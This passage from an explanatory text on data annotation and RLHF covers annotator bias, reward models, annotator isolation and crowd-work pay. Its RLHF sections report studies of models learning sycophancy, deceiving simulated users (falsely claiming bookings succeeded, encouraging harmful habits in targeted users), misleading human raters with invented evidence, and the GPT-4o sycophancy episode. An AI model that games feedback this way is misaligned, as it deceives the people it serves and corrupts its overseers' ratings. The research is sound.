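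A language model that supplies training data can be a single source too. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had three large models each answer 30,000 prompts, trained smaller "student" models on the answers, and then had the large models judge the students against one another. They measured how far each judge's win rate for its own student exceeded the average of both judges' win rates for that student. If one judge gave its student 60% and the other gave that student 40%, the first would be 20% above the average of 50%. The excess was between 16% and 28% in four of six comparisons and close to zero in the two that paired GPT-4o with LLaMA-3.3, perhaps because those two models have similar preferences. This is the dialect problem again, except that the annotator also judges the result. Using an unrelated judge reduces the problem only if that judge has different preferences.

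None of these studies repeats all of Geva's tests with a current model. Together they suggest that annotators still have recognisable personal habits, but that a model's performance may drop only slightly on new annotators when a project has many annotators and chooses them in the same way.

### When one annotator is enough

A second annotator adds little when anyone can check the answer. A competent person copying a figure from a table, for example, will usually get it right, and an occasional audit will find the slips. One annotator can also be enough when the mistakes are mostly random and there are plenty of examples. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives three conditions under which disagreement is mainly random error: people understand the question in the same way, they hold stable views about it, and the interface records those views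 without distorting them. Asking whether a picture contains a bus probably meets all three, but asking whether a comment is toxic often fails the first because people differ on what "toxic" means.

The annotator's taste is the standard for a personal model. In the study by Wang and colleagues, people who built their own YouTube filters could be wrong about which comments they wanted to hide only if they made a slip or changed their minds. Likewise, 100% would be the right score for the dialect filter if it worked only on the annotator's own screen, but not if the site applied it to everyone.

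People's tastes differ enough to make personal models worthwhile. In *You Are What You Annotate* (2023), Deng, Zhang and colleagues gave a model a learned numerical profile of each annotator and had it predict that person's labels. With one of the language models they tried, accuracy rose from 63.0% to 70.0% for labeling emotions in text and from 54.3% to 58.2% for judging which of two texts is funnier. Adding the annotator's identifier to the text, as Geva and colleagues had done, made predictions worse, so the benefit depends on how the model receives information about the annotator. All the test labels came from annotators in the training data, so a new user would have to label some examples first.

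A requester may also want a model that follows their own judgement. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* calls this "extension", because the annotators extend the designers' preferences to more cases than the designers could label themselves. The InstructGPT researchers described their work this way and answered labellers' questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. One annotator who reliably agrees with the requester is enough for this purpose, but it would be misleading to present the result as what users in general prefer.

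Consistent labels have some value in themselves. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that in early experiments, reward models trained on a mix of pairs reflecting opposite preferences tended to learn superficial cues such as text format. A single annotator with a clear standard avoids such conflicts, but so do several with good guidelines.

### Checks a builder can run

The easiest check is to count how many examples each person supplied. If one person supplied a quarter of the data, the engineers can retrain the model without that person's examples and see what changes. They can also give annotators random batches from the same pool and compare how often each person uses each label. If one annotator marks 10% of comments as toxic and the others mark 2%, someone should read the comments that annotator marked. A lone annotator can't be compared with anyone, but the engineers can list the words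 that best predict a "toxic" label and show the list to other people. If the annotator tends to mark comments containing a dialect word as toxic, that word would be near the top of the list, where other people could question it.

The next check is to test the model on labels from people who didn't label its training data, as Geva and colleagues recommend. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) distinguishes two ways of splitting the data. An instance split tests the model on new texts but may keep the same annotators, while an annotator split tests it on new annotators but may keep the same texts. A news site needs its filter to work on new comments and for new readers, so its test set should include both new texts and new annotators. It also helps to report separate scores for familiar and new annotators, as *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*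 (2025) does.

In the dialect example, a random sample of 200 new comments would contain about 20 with the word. An annotator who speaks the dialect would accept about 16 of these, and the filter's score would fall from 100% to about 92%. An annotator who shared the original misreading would leave the score at 100%, so the choice of annotator matters more than the number of comments.

Random samples can also miss rare words. If the word appeared in one comment in 1,000, a sample of 200 would have an 82% chance of missing it. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes earlier work that used artificial test sentences to find out whether a model treats the mere mention of an identity as toxic. The site could test for dialect the same way, by writing harmless sentences with and without the word and comparing the scores, but only if somebody already suspected that the word affected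 them.

Repeated items measure how consistent a person is. The site shows the annotator some of the same comments again a few weeks later, without pointing this out. If there are two possible labels and the annotator picks the wrong one at random with probability e, the two answers will differ with probability 2e(1 − e), which is about 15% for an error rate of 8%. The engineers can estimate e from the share of changed answers, as long as the mistakes on the two occasions are independent. Repeats should be spread over several sessions, because a person's judgement may also shift during the work. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) examines this possibility.

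The annotator who misreads the dialect word would give the same answer every time and get a perfect score. Ghafouri and colleagues make the same point about an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative". Sylolypavan and colleagues propose leaving out experts whose labels a model can't learn to reproduce. This would also keep the annotator, because a model could very easily learn their rule.

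Removing inconsistent annotators can also have large effects. When Ghafouri and colleagues excluded the most inconsistent ones, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. A builder should therefore compare results with and without those annotators before discarding their labels.

Repeat labels from one annotator are most useful alongside labels from new people. If the annotator often changes their answers, the cause may be haste, fatigue or comments that are hard to judge. If their answers are consistent but regularly differ from a new person's on one kind of comment, the two are following different rules. The labels can't show which rule is right, so someone has to ask both people for their reasons and consult the readers whose comments the filter would hide.

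## What happens when people's ratings train a language model?

A filter trained on a biased annotator's labels copies the bias. Training a language model on ratings can cause a worse problem, because the model writes the text that people rate, and training can change that text in whatever way gets better ratings.

Suppose the news site adds an assistant that answers readers' questions about its articles. A question like "why are people angry about the new bus routes?" has no single right answer, but most people could read two answers and say which is better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on choices like these. In reinforcement learning, a model tries things and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well.

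### From comparisons to a trained model

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Sample answers. The engineers collect questions and have the model write several answers to each.
2. Collect comparisons. Raters pick the better of two answers, or rank several.
3. Fit a reward model. A second model learns to give each answer a score, so that the answers people chose score higher than the ones they rejected.
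4. Train the language model against the reward model. The language model answers new questions, the reward model scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

No person reads the answers in step 4. The engineers can later collect comparisons of the new model's answers and repeat the process.

Step 4 usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. The reward model has learned only from the kinds of answers people compared, so without the penalty the language model might drift towards strange answers that the reward model overrates.

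*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* describes how OpenAI used this procedure for InstructGPT. About 40 contractors first wrote example answers for the model to imitate, then ranked between four and nine of its answers to each prompt. Ranking nine answers yields 36 pairs, which is much quicker than comparing two at a time. Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the original GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons. On tasks that supplied a source text, InstructGPT models made up information about half as often as GPT-3 (21% against 41%).

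To save money, the researchers had only one contractor label most of the comparisons. When two contractors judged the same pair, they agreed 72.6% of the time, so a second label would have contradicted the first in more than a quarter of cases.

### What a 60/40 split conceals

Most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns scores into the chance of winning a comparison. Write r(A) for the score of answer A. The chance that a rater prefers A to B is

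P(A beats B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The predicted chance that a rater chooses answer A depends only on how far A's score exceeds the other answer's. The chance is 50% if the gap is 0, 73% if it is 1, and 88% if it is 2. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of −ln P(chosen answer beats rejected answer). If raters choose A 60% of the time, the best gap is ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41.

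At least three different situations produce that split among 100 raters:

- People disagree. Sixty firmly prefer A and 40 firmly prefer B.
- Everyone is unsure. All 100 lean slightly towards A, and each picks it with a probability of 60%.
- Most people don't care. Twenty prefer A, and the other 80 see no difference but have to choose, so they pick at random.

The reward gap is 0.41 every time, but the site might want to respond differently, perhaps by offering both answers if readers really disagree. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines this problem, including how a forced choice hides neutral answers.

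Asking the same people again would help explain a 60/40 split. If raters firmly disagreed, all of them would repeat their first choice. If everyone were unsure, 52% would (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), and if most didn't care, 60% would. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that most practical learning methods can't use anonymous comparisons to estimate how much people differ, but that pairs of choices by the same person make this possible. With one rating per pair, the site collects only a single vote, and the reward model estimates the split from votes on similar pairs.

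Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this missing information "hidden context", which covers anything that affects a rating but that the reward model doesn't receive, such as who gave the rating. They imagine a chatbot that advises students on college applications and learns from its customers' feedback. Most customers are well off and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This benefits the majority a little, but the students who need the grant may never hear of it.

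Votes can favour the answer with the lower average benefit. Suppose 70% of students slightly prefer an answer without the grant, with a gap in benefit of 1, and 30% strongly prefer one that includes it, with a gap of 3. The first group votes to leave it out 73% of the time and the second group 5% of the time, so leaving it out wins about 53% of comparisons. But including it has the higher average benefit, by 0.3 × 3 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.2.

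More students with one vote each would only confirm the 53%. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, prove that repeated comparisons by the same person on the same task can recover the right ranking. Each time the difference in average benefit halves, the number of comparisons needed rises by only a roughly fixed amount. Even so, real datasets often have too few. Aiyer and Shao cite one from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers, in which 90,000 users cast 240,000 votes, an average of fewer than three each. Their proof also assumes that a person's repeated choices are independent, but a real person may remember their first choice and stick to it.

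Comparisons also don't record what the rater noticed. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that comparison labels alone can't separate what raters value from what caught their attention or what they chose by default, and that collecting more of the same labels doesn't help. Raters who choose a summary with an invented quotation might like vivid quotations, or they might not have checked whether the quotation was real.

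### How training amplifies what raters reward

Feedback gaming occurs when a model learns to get good ratings by misleading or flattering the rater instead of doing the task well. This can happen without anyone intending it. A rater with two minutes can't check a summary against a 5,000-word report, so raters prefer some summaries that contain invented quotations. The reward model then scores convincing quotations highly, and the language model produces more of them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly warns about raters who reward a confident answer even when it is wrong.

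In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) derive how training affects sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a user's false belief. In the ideal version of step 4, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of training relative to the penalty for change, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. If every agreeing answer scores higher than every correction by the same gap g, training multiplies the odds of agreeing by e^(βg).

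Suppose the site's assistant agrees with readers' mistakes 20% of the time, and raters prefer agreement to correction by 60 to 40. The gap is 0.41, so the odds of agreeing rise by a factor of 1.5 for each unit of β. The assistant would agree 27% of the time with β at 1, 66% with β at 5, and 94% with β at 10. At the two higher values, a modest preference among raters becomes the assistant's usual behaviour. If the assistant had agreed only 0.1% of the time at the start, it would still agree less than 1% of the time with β at 5, so a model that initially gives the correct answer a very high probability has some protection.

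In practice, rewards vary from answer to answer, and when training pushes strongly towards high rewards, a few flattering answers with very high scores can affect the model more than the average does. To see how often the average favours agreement, Shapira and colleagues added hints of a wrong belief to factual questions. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The answers that agreed had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions.

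They then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers made sycophancy more common on questions where the reward favoured agreement and less common on the others, so optimising for a reward based on human ratings can also make a model more truthful. The 30–40% figure comes from questions built to include a false belief and answers written for the study, so it doesn't show how often ordinary conversations have this problem.

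### Training on users' thumbs

Paid raters usually judge other people's conversations, while users rate their own, and do it for free. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what a chatbot might learn from users' thumbs up and thumbs down. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model that had already been safety-trained. It talked to users simulated by other language models, which rated the conversations. The researchers trained it towards the conversations with especially good ratings and away from those with especially bad ones, then repeated the process with the new model.

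| Setting | Why a bad answer could get a good rating | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | The user wants support for a harmful desire | To encourage it, including drug use and violence |
| Booking help | The user can't see that the booking tool has failed | To claim the booking succeeded, or to discourage the trip |
| Advice about a risky action | The user who goes ahead has a good experience at first | To leave out the risks |
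| Political questions | The user enjoys agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In the booking setting, users tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted an error, so training penalised honesty. The users' ratings were reasonable given what they could see, because they could not see the failed booking.

In the therapy setting, it seemed unrealistic that every user would reward the model for encouraging a harmful habit, so Williams and colleagues divided the users into "gameable" ones, who would, and others, who wouldn't. Even when only 2% were gameable, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and encourage their habits, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The descriptions of gameable users hinted that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the result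 held without those hints.

Selective harm like this is hard to find because a small random sample of conversations may contain none of it. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity didn't reveal it either. When 2% of users were gameable, the trained model scored about the same as the original.

The researchers tried two kinds of safeguard. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting, even when they made up 75% of the data, but it did improve scores on the standard tests. The other safeguard used a second language model, GPT-4o-mini, to filter out harmful conversations before training. This often helped, though no version of the filter was clearly best. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from falsely claiming that a booking had succeeded, but the model learned to steer users away from booking instead, for example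 by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Users would eventually discover a missing ticket, but they might never realise that the model had raised doubts about the weather because of a software error.

The study's main weakness is that no real people took part. The researchers wrote the instructions that determined how simulated users rated, and they call the risky-action setting unrealistic. The study therefore shows what training on such ratings can do, but not how many people would give them. The 2% result weakens this objection, because it requires only a small minority to give such ratings. The models were small by current standards, although harmful behaviour also rose in models from another family with up to 27 billion parameters.

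### Can training make people worse judges?

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people judge a model's outputs from before and after RLHF, without telling them which were which. In one task, the model answered a question about a long passage and argued for its answer, and people had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. In the other, it wrote a program, and people had ten minutes to read and test it. The raters were 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew the programming language.

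| Task and reward used in training | Change in approval (percentage points) | Raters' error rate, before and after | Share of wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, reward model for this task | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

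Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. They also wrote programs that were harder to read but often passed the tests that raters devised. Between 71% and 90% of the raters made more errors on the trained model's outputs.

The question-answering results have a serious problem. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found in the code that training cut the passages from around 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) to fewer than 500. In about 86–88% of cases, the language model didn't have enough of the passage to work out the answer. The reward model was not given the passage at all, so it could not assess whether answers were correct. The language model could therefore seldom learn to answer correctly,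 and sounding persuasive was almost the only way for it to earn more reward.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, supplying the passages and using a newer language model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model, it learned little, though its accuracy didn't fall as its reward rose. They didn't repeat the human study, so nobody knows whether raters would have judged the corrected model better or worse.

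Wen's team replied in an online version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They said that many companies cut texts short to save computing power, and that withholding the passage from the reward model simulates people who have no time to check a long text. The second point is reasonable, since raters often judge without the evidence. But a company that also hid the evidence from the model it was training would lose most of the benefit of training it. The experiment is better evidence about what happens when a model can't find the right answer than about RLHF in general.

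The programming result is better supported. Training also cut off about a third of the programming problems, and a limit on length may have encouraged dense code, but the critics say they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. They also accept the broader risk. Carroll was one of two lead authors on the study with simulated users, and the critics point out that training on user feedback has already caused this kind of problem in a real product.

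### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

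OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a fuller account of the update, which had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. Because OpenAI released them together and called its explanation an early assessment, it's unclear how much of the sycophancy came from the user ratings alone.

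The checks before release failed to catch the problem. OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, but none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy. A small group of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users had responded well. The model had been trained partly on users' approval, so if it had learned to please people at the expense of their interests, it would have scored better on a test of whether people were pleased. Ziegler and colleagues had warned in 2019 against evaluating a model with the labellers who trained it, and the same problem can arise when the evaluators are different people with the same weakness.

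OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the metrics looked good. The second change gives more weight to the judgement of a few expert testers. They were right this time, but a small group of testers can all miss the same problem.

### AI critiques for the rater

A second language model can help the rater by pointing out possible mistakes in the answer, or two models can argue for opposite answers while the rater decides. This could address the central weakness, that the rater sees too little. For example, a model with access to the booking log could show the user the error message.

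A rater can check a critique that includes evidence, such as an error message or a line from the article. If the critique only asserts that an answer is wrong, the rater still depends on one judge, the critic. The critic may also miss the same mistakes as the model that wrote the answer if the two had similar training. In work on illegal posts, Sekwenz and colleagues found that people resisted misleading help much better when they saw arguments on several sides instead of one recommendation. Wen and colleagues observe that most research on AI assistance hasn't tested it on subtle, misleading errors, the kind that feedback gaming would produce.

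### AI feedback against written principles

Another approach replaces most of the human ratings with a language model's. Developers write a list of principles, such as preferring the answer that is more honest about its uncertainty. The language model picks which of two answers fits the principles better, and developers train the reward model on its choices. Anthropic introduced a well-known version, called Constitutional AI, in 2022.

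An AI judge can compare far more answers than a person can, without getting bored or wanting agreement about its own life. Shapira and colleagues think their results support AI feedback because it may avoid passing on human raters' biases, but they didn't test it. The closest evidence comes from Williams and colleagues, who gave one version of their filter a written set of principles. That version didn't clearly improve on one with a generic instruction to look for harm. The filter only removed conversations that users had already rated, so this wasn't a full test of AI feedback.

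This remedy mostly shifts the dependence from raters to the people who write the principles and the model that judges by them. The writers decide what counts as a good answer, and the model interprets the principles in each case. If the model overrates fluent arguments, it will do so in every comparison, whereas 40 contractors would make at least some different mistakes. In their work on preference leakage, Li and colleagues found that AI judges often favoured models that had learned from the judges' own output. Still, outsiders can read written principles and object to them, which they can't do with a rater's private taste. A community could also write the principles.

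### Rewards that a program can check

For some tasks, a program can check the answer instead of a person. It can run code against a set of tests or check each step of a mathematical proof, so a model can't raise its score with flattery.

An automatic reward still depends on someone's choice of what to check. In Wen and colleagues' programming task, a program automatically earned the training reward if it passed the two simplest tests for the problem. They chose this rule to imitate human raters, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The trained model's wrong programs often passed the raters' tests as well. Wen and colleagues also tried rewarding models for true correctness, which for programs meant passing the full set of tests, an average of 34 per problem. With this reward, correctness improved, and wrong outputs misled people far less often.

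With a thorough test, this remedy removes the rater's approval from training. Training still depends on whoever wrote the test, but people can inspect a test and extend it when they find a gap, which they can't do with a rater's impression. The remedy only works for qualities a program can check. In the InstructGPT project, open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of customers' prompts, and no program can check whether a poem is moving or whether advice is kind. Even a booking assistant needs rewards from both tests and raters, since a program can confirm that the ticket exists but not that the assistant explained the options fairly.

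### Several raters for each answer

Using more raters reduces the influence of any one person's mood or carelessness and makes it harder for a model to tailor its answers to an individual. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the paid annotator who will judge it, so it can exploit only weaknesses that many annotators share. A conversation with a user gives the model much more information about that person.

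Shapira and colleagues suggest a related reason to separate the rater from the user. Users may reward an answer for agreeing with a mistaken belief that an independent rater may not share. The researchers therefore conjecture, but haven't tested, that models trained on users' ratings of their own conversations will become more sycophantic.

A majority vote can't correct a weakness that most raters share, and can make it worse. In Wen and colleagues' study, raters accepted 46.7% of wrong answers before the language model was trained with the general reward model and 70.2% afterwards. If every wrong answer had that same chance of convincing each rater independently, a majority vote of five would accept 44% of wrong answers before training, slightly fewer than a single rater, but 84% afterwards. Adding more voters would raise the 84% further, because each voter is more likely than not to be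 fooled.

Adding raters doesn't help when none of them can see the relevant fact. Five people who read a model's message "your flight is booked" may all approve it, but one person with access to the booking log would be a better judge than all five. If there is no log, the site could ask for the rating after the traveller has tried to board.

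## What does isolation do to annotators and their labels?

An annotator can check a booking log to see whether a ticket exists, but the log doesn't show how to rate an assistant that booked the right flight but ignored the traveller's budget. If the guidelines don't cover that case, an isolated annotator has to decide alone. Many annotators also never see the model's results, so they don't find out what it learned from their answers.

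Each kind of isolation can damage labels in its own way. Suppose the news site has 20 annotators, and its guidelines still don't mention sarcasm:

- Annotators who can't talk to one another develop private rules. Twelve might label sarcastic comments as toxic and eight might not, each quite consistently, without anyone noticing that there are two rules.
- Annotators who can't reach the requester have to guess what it wants. If they can still talk to one another, all 20 may settle on the same wrong guess.
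- Annotators who never see the filter at work don't learn that it hides harmless jokes because of their labels, so they have no reason to label differently.

Annotators may also drift, applying a rule differently after a few months, or quit and take their understanding of the task with them. Very little of the evidence for these effects comes from experiments. Most of it comes from workers' own accounts or from comparisons between groups that differed in several ways, so it gives a better idea of how isolation might harm labels than of how much.

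### Asking the requester directly

The most detailed comparison of annotators with and without direct access to the requester comes from IBM. *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (Rosenthal, Hanafi et al., 2025) followed two groups of professional annotators for about a year. Seven internal annotators worked for the same company as the researchers and could reach them by email, chat and video call. Forty external annotators worked through an outside annotation company and could send questions only through its representative, who met the researchers weekly and decided how to pass their feedback on to the annotators.

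Both groups wrote test conversations for a chatbot that looks up passages in a collection of documents before answering. The annotator asked a question, checked the passages the chatbot had found, searched for better ones, corrected the answer, and asked the next question. The researchers wanted conversations that drew on many different passages and in which the chatbot often needed correcting. In a small pilot, both groups wrote conversations that were too easy. The researchers sent both groups clearer instructions and new examples, held online meetings with the internal annotators, and then began the main task.

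| Average per conversation | External, pilot | Internal, pilot | External, main task | Internal, main task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns (a question and its answer) | 4.0 | 3.7 | 4.2 | 7.6 |
| Answers the annotator edited | 1.1 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 7.0 |
| Unique relevant passages | 4.5 | 4.0 | 7.3 | 17.1 |
| Edited answers per turn | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| Unique passages per turn | 1.13 | 1.08 | 1.74 | 2.25 |

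In the main task, the internal annotators' conversations had more than twice as many edits and passages, but they were also 80% longer. Per turn, the internal group had about 30% more of both. It had already edited a larger share of answers in the pilot, so direct contact may not explain its lead in edits. Its lead in passages per turn is better evidence of an effect from direct contact, because it appeared only after the pilot.

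Internal annotators then reviewed conversations from both groups and accepted 87% of the internal ones and 69% of the external ones. The underlying difference was probably larger, because the annotation company had already rejected 309 of the 800 external conversations. If the external conversations the IBM reviewers saw were typical of those the company had accepted, only about 42% of the original 800 would have passed both checks.

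Pay could explain much of this. Internal annotators earned an hourly wage, while external ones earned a fee for each accepted conversation, so an extra turn meant more work for them at the same pay. The average times fit this explanation. Internal annotators took 60 to 75 minutes per conversation, or roughly 8 to 10 minutes per turn, and external ones took 30 to 45 minutes, or roughly 7 to 11 per turn. The external annotators may have worked just as long on each turn and stopped sooner. The similar pilot results don't rule this out, because the form of pay matters more once a good conversation takes much longer to write than an easy one.

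The groups also differed in experience. Five of the seven internal annotators had at least five years' experience, while 16 of the 24 external annotators who answered a survey had less than three. The reviewers were also judging their own group's work. Automatic checks gave some support for their rejections, flagging a problem in 74% of the external conversations they rejected, but also in 60% of those they accepted. Their standard for acceptance was fairly forgiving, since they accepted 72% of a set of conversations written by a language model, even though these drew on only 4.6 unique passages on average.

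The researchers' account of the questions they received is more informative than the scores. Many early faults in the external conversations matched problems that the internal annotators had raised directly with the researchers. Both groups had apparently found the same parts of the task confusing, but the external group never commented on the tutorials, so the researchers had to discover its confusion from its finished work.

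Some external annotators also seem to have developed their own rules. When the survey asked for the order of steps within a turn, all seven internal annotators answered correctly. Several external annotators didn't, including three of the ten who had written more than 100 conversations, so practice alone hadn't corrected them. Rosenthal and colleagues suggest building feedback into the software for annotators whom the requester can't reach, such as hints that pop up when a conversation uses too few passages. This may be hard to do well, because external annotators saw less value in the hints. Asked how much quality would suffer without them, on a scale from 1 to 5, they gave an average of 2.88, compared with 4.29 for internal annotators.

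Working closely with a small internal group limited how much the researchers could collect. Over the year, the external group wrote about 5,000 conversations and the internal group about 1,500. The external group wrote more because it was larger. The internal annotators wrote more per person (about 214 conversations against 125), though nobody reported how many hours each group worked. The researchers also say the external group's questions were more diverse. They recommend using the internal group's questions to fix the guidelines, having the external group write most of the conversations, and then having the internal group review and repair them.

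The study can't separate the effects of the two kinds of contact, because the internal annotators met the researchers both individually and as a group. Some of their advantage may have come from hearing one another's questions.

### Conversations the requester doesn't see

Workers on a platform with no messaging system may still talk to one another. Gray, Ali and colleagues (2016), in *The Crowd is a Collaborative Network*, studied four platforms, including Mechanical Turk, between 2013 and 2015. They interviewed 118 workers in India and collected 1,364 survey responses from India and the United States. Workers helped one another open accounts and get paid, shared news of good tasks and reliable requesters, and sometimes did tasks together.

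A married couple, Poonam and Sanjay (both pseudonyms), handed each other tasks because Poonam was better at judging search results and Sanjay was better at anything visual. Another worker, Kali, asked her sons to help sort search terms and adult content because they recognised more of the words. In each case, the requester would have received the labels under one worker's account, with no sign that anyone else was involved.

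This hidden help only partly makes up for the requester's absence. When asked what they typically did about instructions they didn't understand, roughly 5% of workers said they asked on a forum or blog, and another 5% said they asked a friend or relative who did similar work.

In *The Communication Network Within the Crowd*, Yin, Gray and colleagues (2016) tried to map every connection between workers on Mechanical Turk. They paid $1 for a task in which workers exchanged nicknames with people they knew and marked each other on a shared map. The 10,354 participants were probably close to everyone active on the site at the time. Only 13.4% had a connection on the map, but 59.1% used at least one forum, including more than half of those with no connection. These figures imply that a little under 40% neither reported a contact nor used a forum. Even that may overstate isolation, because some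 workers probably had contacts they didn't add.

Hidden contact between annotators matters because requesters often combine labels as if they were independent. Suppose three people label a comment, each has a 20% chance of being wrong, and the requester takes the majority answer. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong about 10% of the time. If two of them confer and always give the same answer, they outvote the third, and the majority is wrong 20% of the time, no better than one person. Their agreement also makes the label look more reliable. Conferring might instead correct a mistake, which researchers have tested by letting annotators talk openly. But a requester who doesn't know that two annotators spoke can't tell whether they corrected a mistake or shared one.

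Neither study measured how often workers share answers. In the United States, 83.2% of connected pairs discussed tasks, but much of this discussion was about which tasks were worth doing. Workers may still share answers most often when instructions are unclear, because that is when they have most reason to ask for help. Sharing does most harm in those cases, because the requester most needs separate opinions there.

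Labels can also lack independence even when annotators don't share answers. Yin and colleagues found that connected workers tended to live in the same country, have similar experience and prefer the same kinds of task. A worker who recommends a task to a friend is likely to bring in someone similar. In a separate task that Gray and colleagues posted on Mechanical Turk, 41.3% of the 4,856 responses came from people who had heard about it on a forum, and 36.0% came from people who had found it by searching the site. Three people from one forum could miss the same problem in a comment even if they never discussed it.

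### When disagreement costs money

Connected workers also had a slightly higher average approval rate (the share of a worker's submissions that requesters accept), at 98.6% against 97.4% for unconnected workers. This is only a correlation. Contacts may help people avoid bad requesters, or successful workers may stay longer and make more contacts.

A one-point difference in approval rate can considerably affect a worker's income. Gray and colleagues report that even a rate in the low 90s shut people out of most tasks on Mechanical Turk. Similar thresholds are still in use. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), a study of persuasion and deception between AI systems, recruited only annotators with an approval rate of at least 99%, which requires at least 99 accepted submissions for every rejection.

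Such rules can pay annotators more for a dishonest label than for an honest one. Suppose the news site pays ten cents for a label, but only if it matches the majority. An annotator considers a sarcastic comment harmless but thinks there is an 80% chance that most others will call it toxic. On average, the honest label earns two cents and the dishonest one earns eight. If everyone makes the same calculation, they will all label the comment toxic, even if they all think it is harmless, and the site will conclude that its guidelines are clear.

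Munir and colleagues reviewed research in which workers describe this kind of pressure, including penalties that apply across a whole platform. This second-hand testimony is evidence that workers feel they have to conform, but not of how many labels they change as a result.

The experimental evidence on pay suggests a smaller effect. Beck and colleagues found that an accuracy bonus made no clear difference, and they saw only a weak tendency for annotators to save effort by leaving errors unreported. But those annotators were checking figures that had right answers, so they had little reason to hide an opinion, and the chance of a bonus may affect people less than the threat of losing pay.

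High approval rates don't guarantee that annotators will agree. In *Inter-Agent Influence*, a pair of annotators rated each of 53 transcripts, and the pairs gave the same answer to only 68% of the yes-or-no questions in the first part, a kappa of 0.27. The researchers also read 48 cases in which annotators had disagreed with an automatic scorer. They found that, for three persuasion techniques, the examples in the instructions were broader than the definitions. The scorer tended to follow the examples, while the annotators tended to follow the definitions. If the annotators' pay had depended on matching the scorer, they would have had a reason to hide the disagreement that exposed this flaw.

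Some requesters isolate annotators deliberately. For *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), 46 contractors with degrees in the relevant subjects graded documents for $35 an hour. A separate team handled all contact with them, so the researchers who wrote the guidelines could not influence individual answers. This separation makes sense when the annotators' judgements will test the researchers' own method. But questions about ambiguities then have to go through the separate team, as they did through the intermediary at IBM.

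The same team could exclude annotators for low agreement with the others. It excluded one, and restoring that person's 14 reviews changed the main result only from 72.4% to 72.3%. The rule would do more damage on the news site, where the only annotator who understood a dialect word might disagree with everyone else and be right.

### Labelling the same tweet on different days

Annotators who start with a shared understanding of the labels can come to apply them differently. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues had three students label 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of South Africa and Botswana, as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. The students, all native speakers, first discussed their disagreements over 65 training tweets, then worked through seven batches separately, without seeing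 one another's labels. The labelling tool had a field for comments, but the project didn't use it.

Agreement fell from a kappa of 0.92 in the first batch of tweets to 0.60 in the last. It also varied with the time between the first and last students' labels for the same tweet.

| Time between first and last label | Tweets | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 901 | 0.98 |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 |
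| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 |
| Over 1 day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

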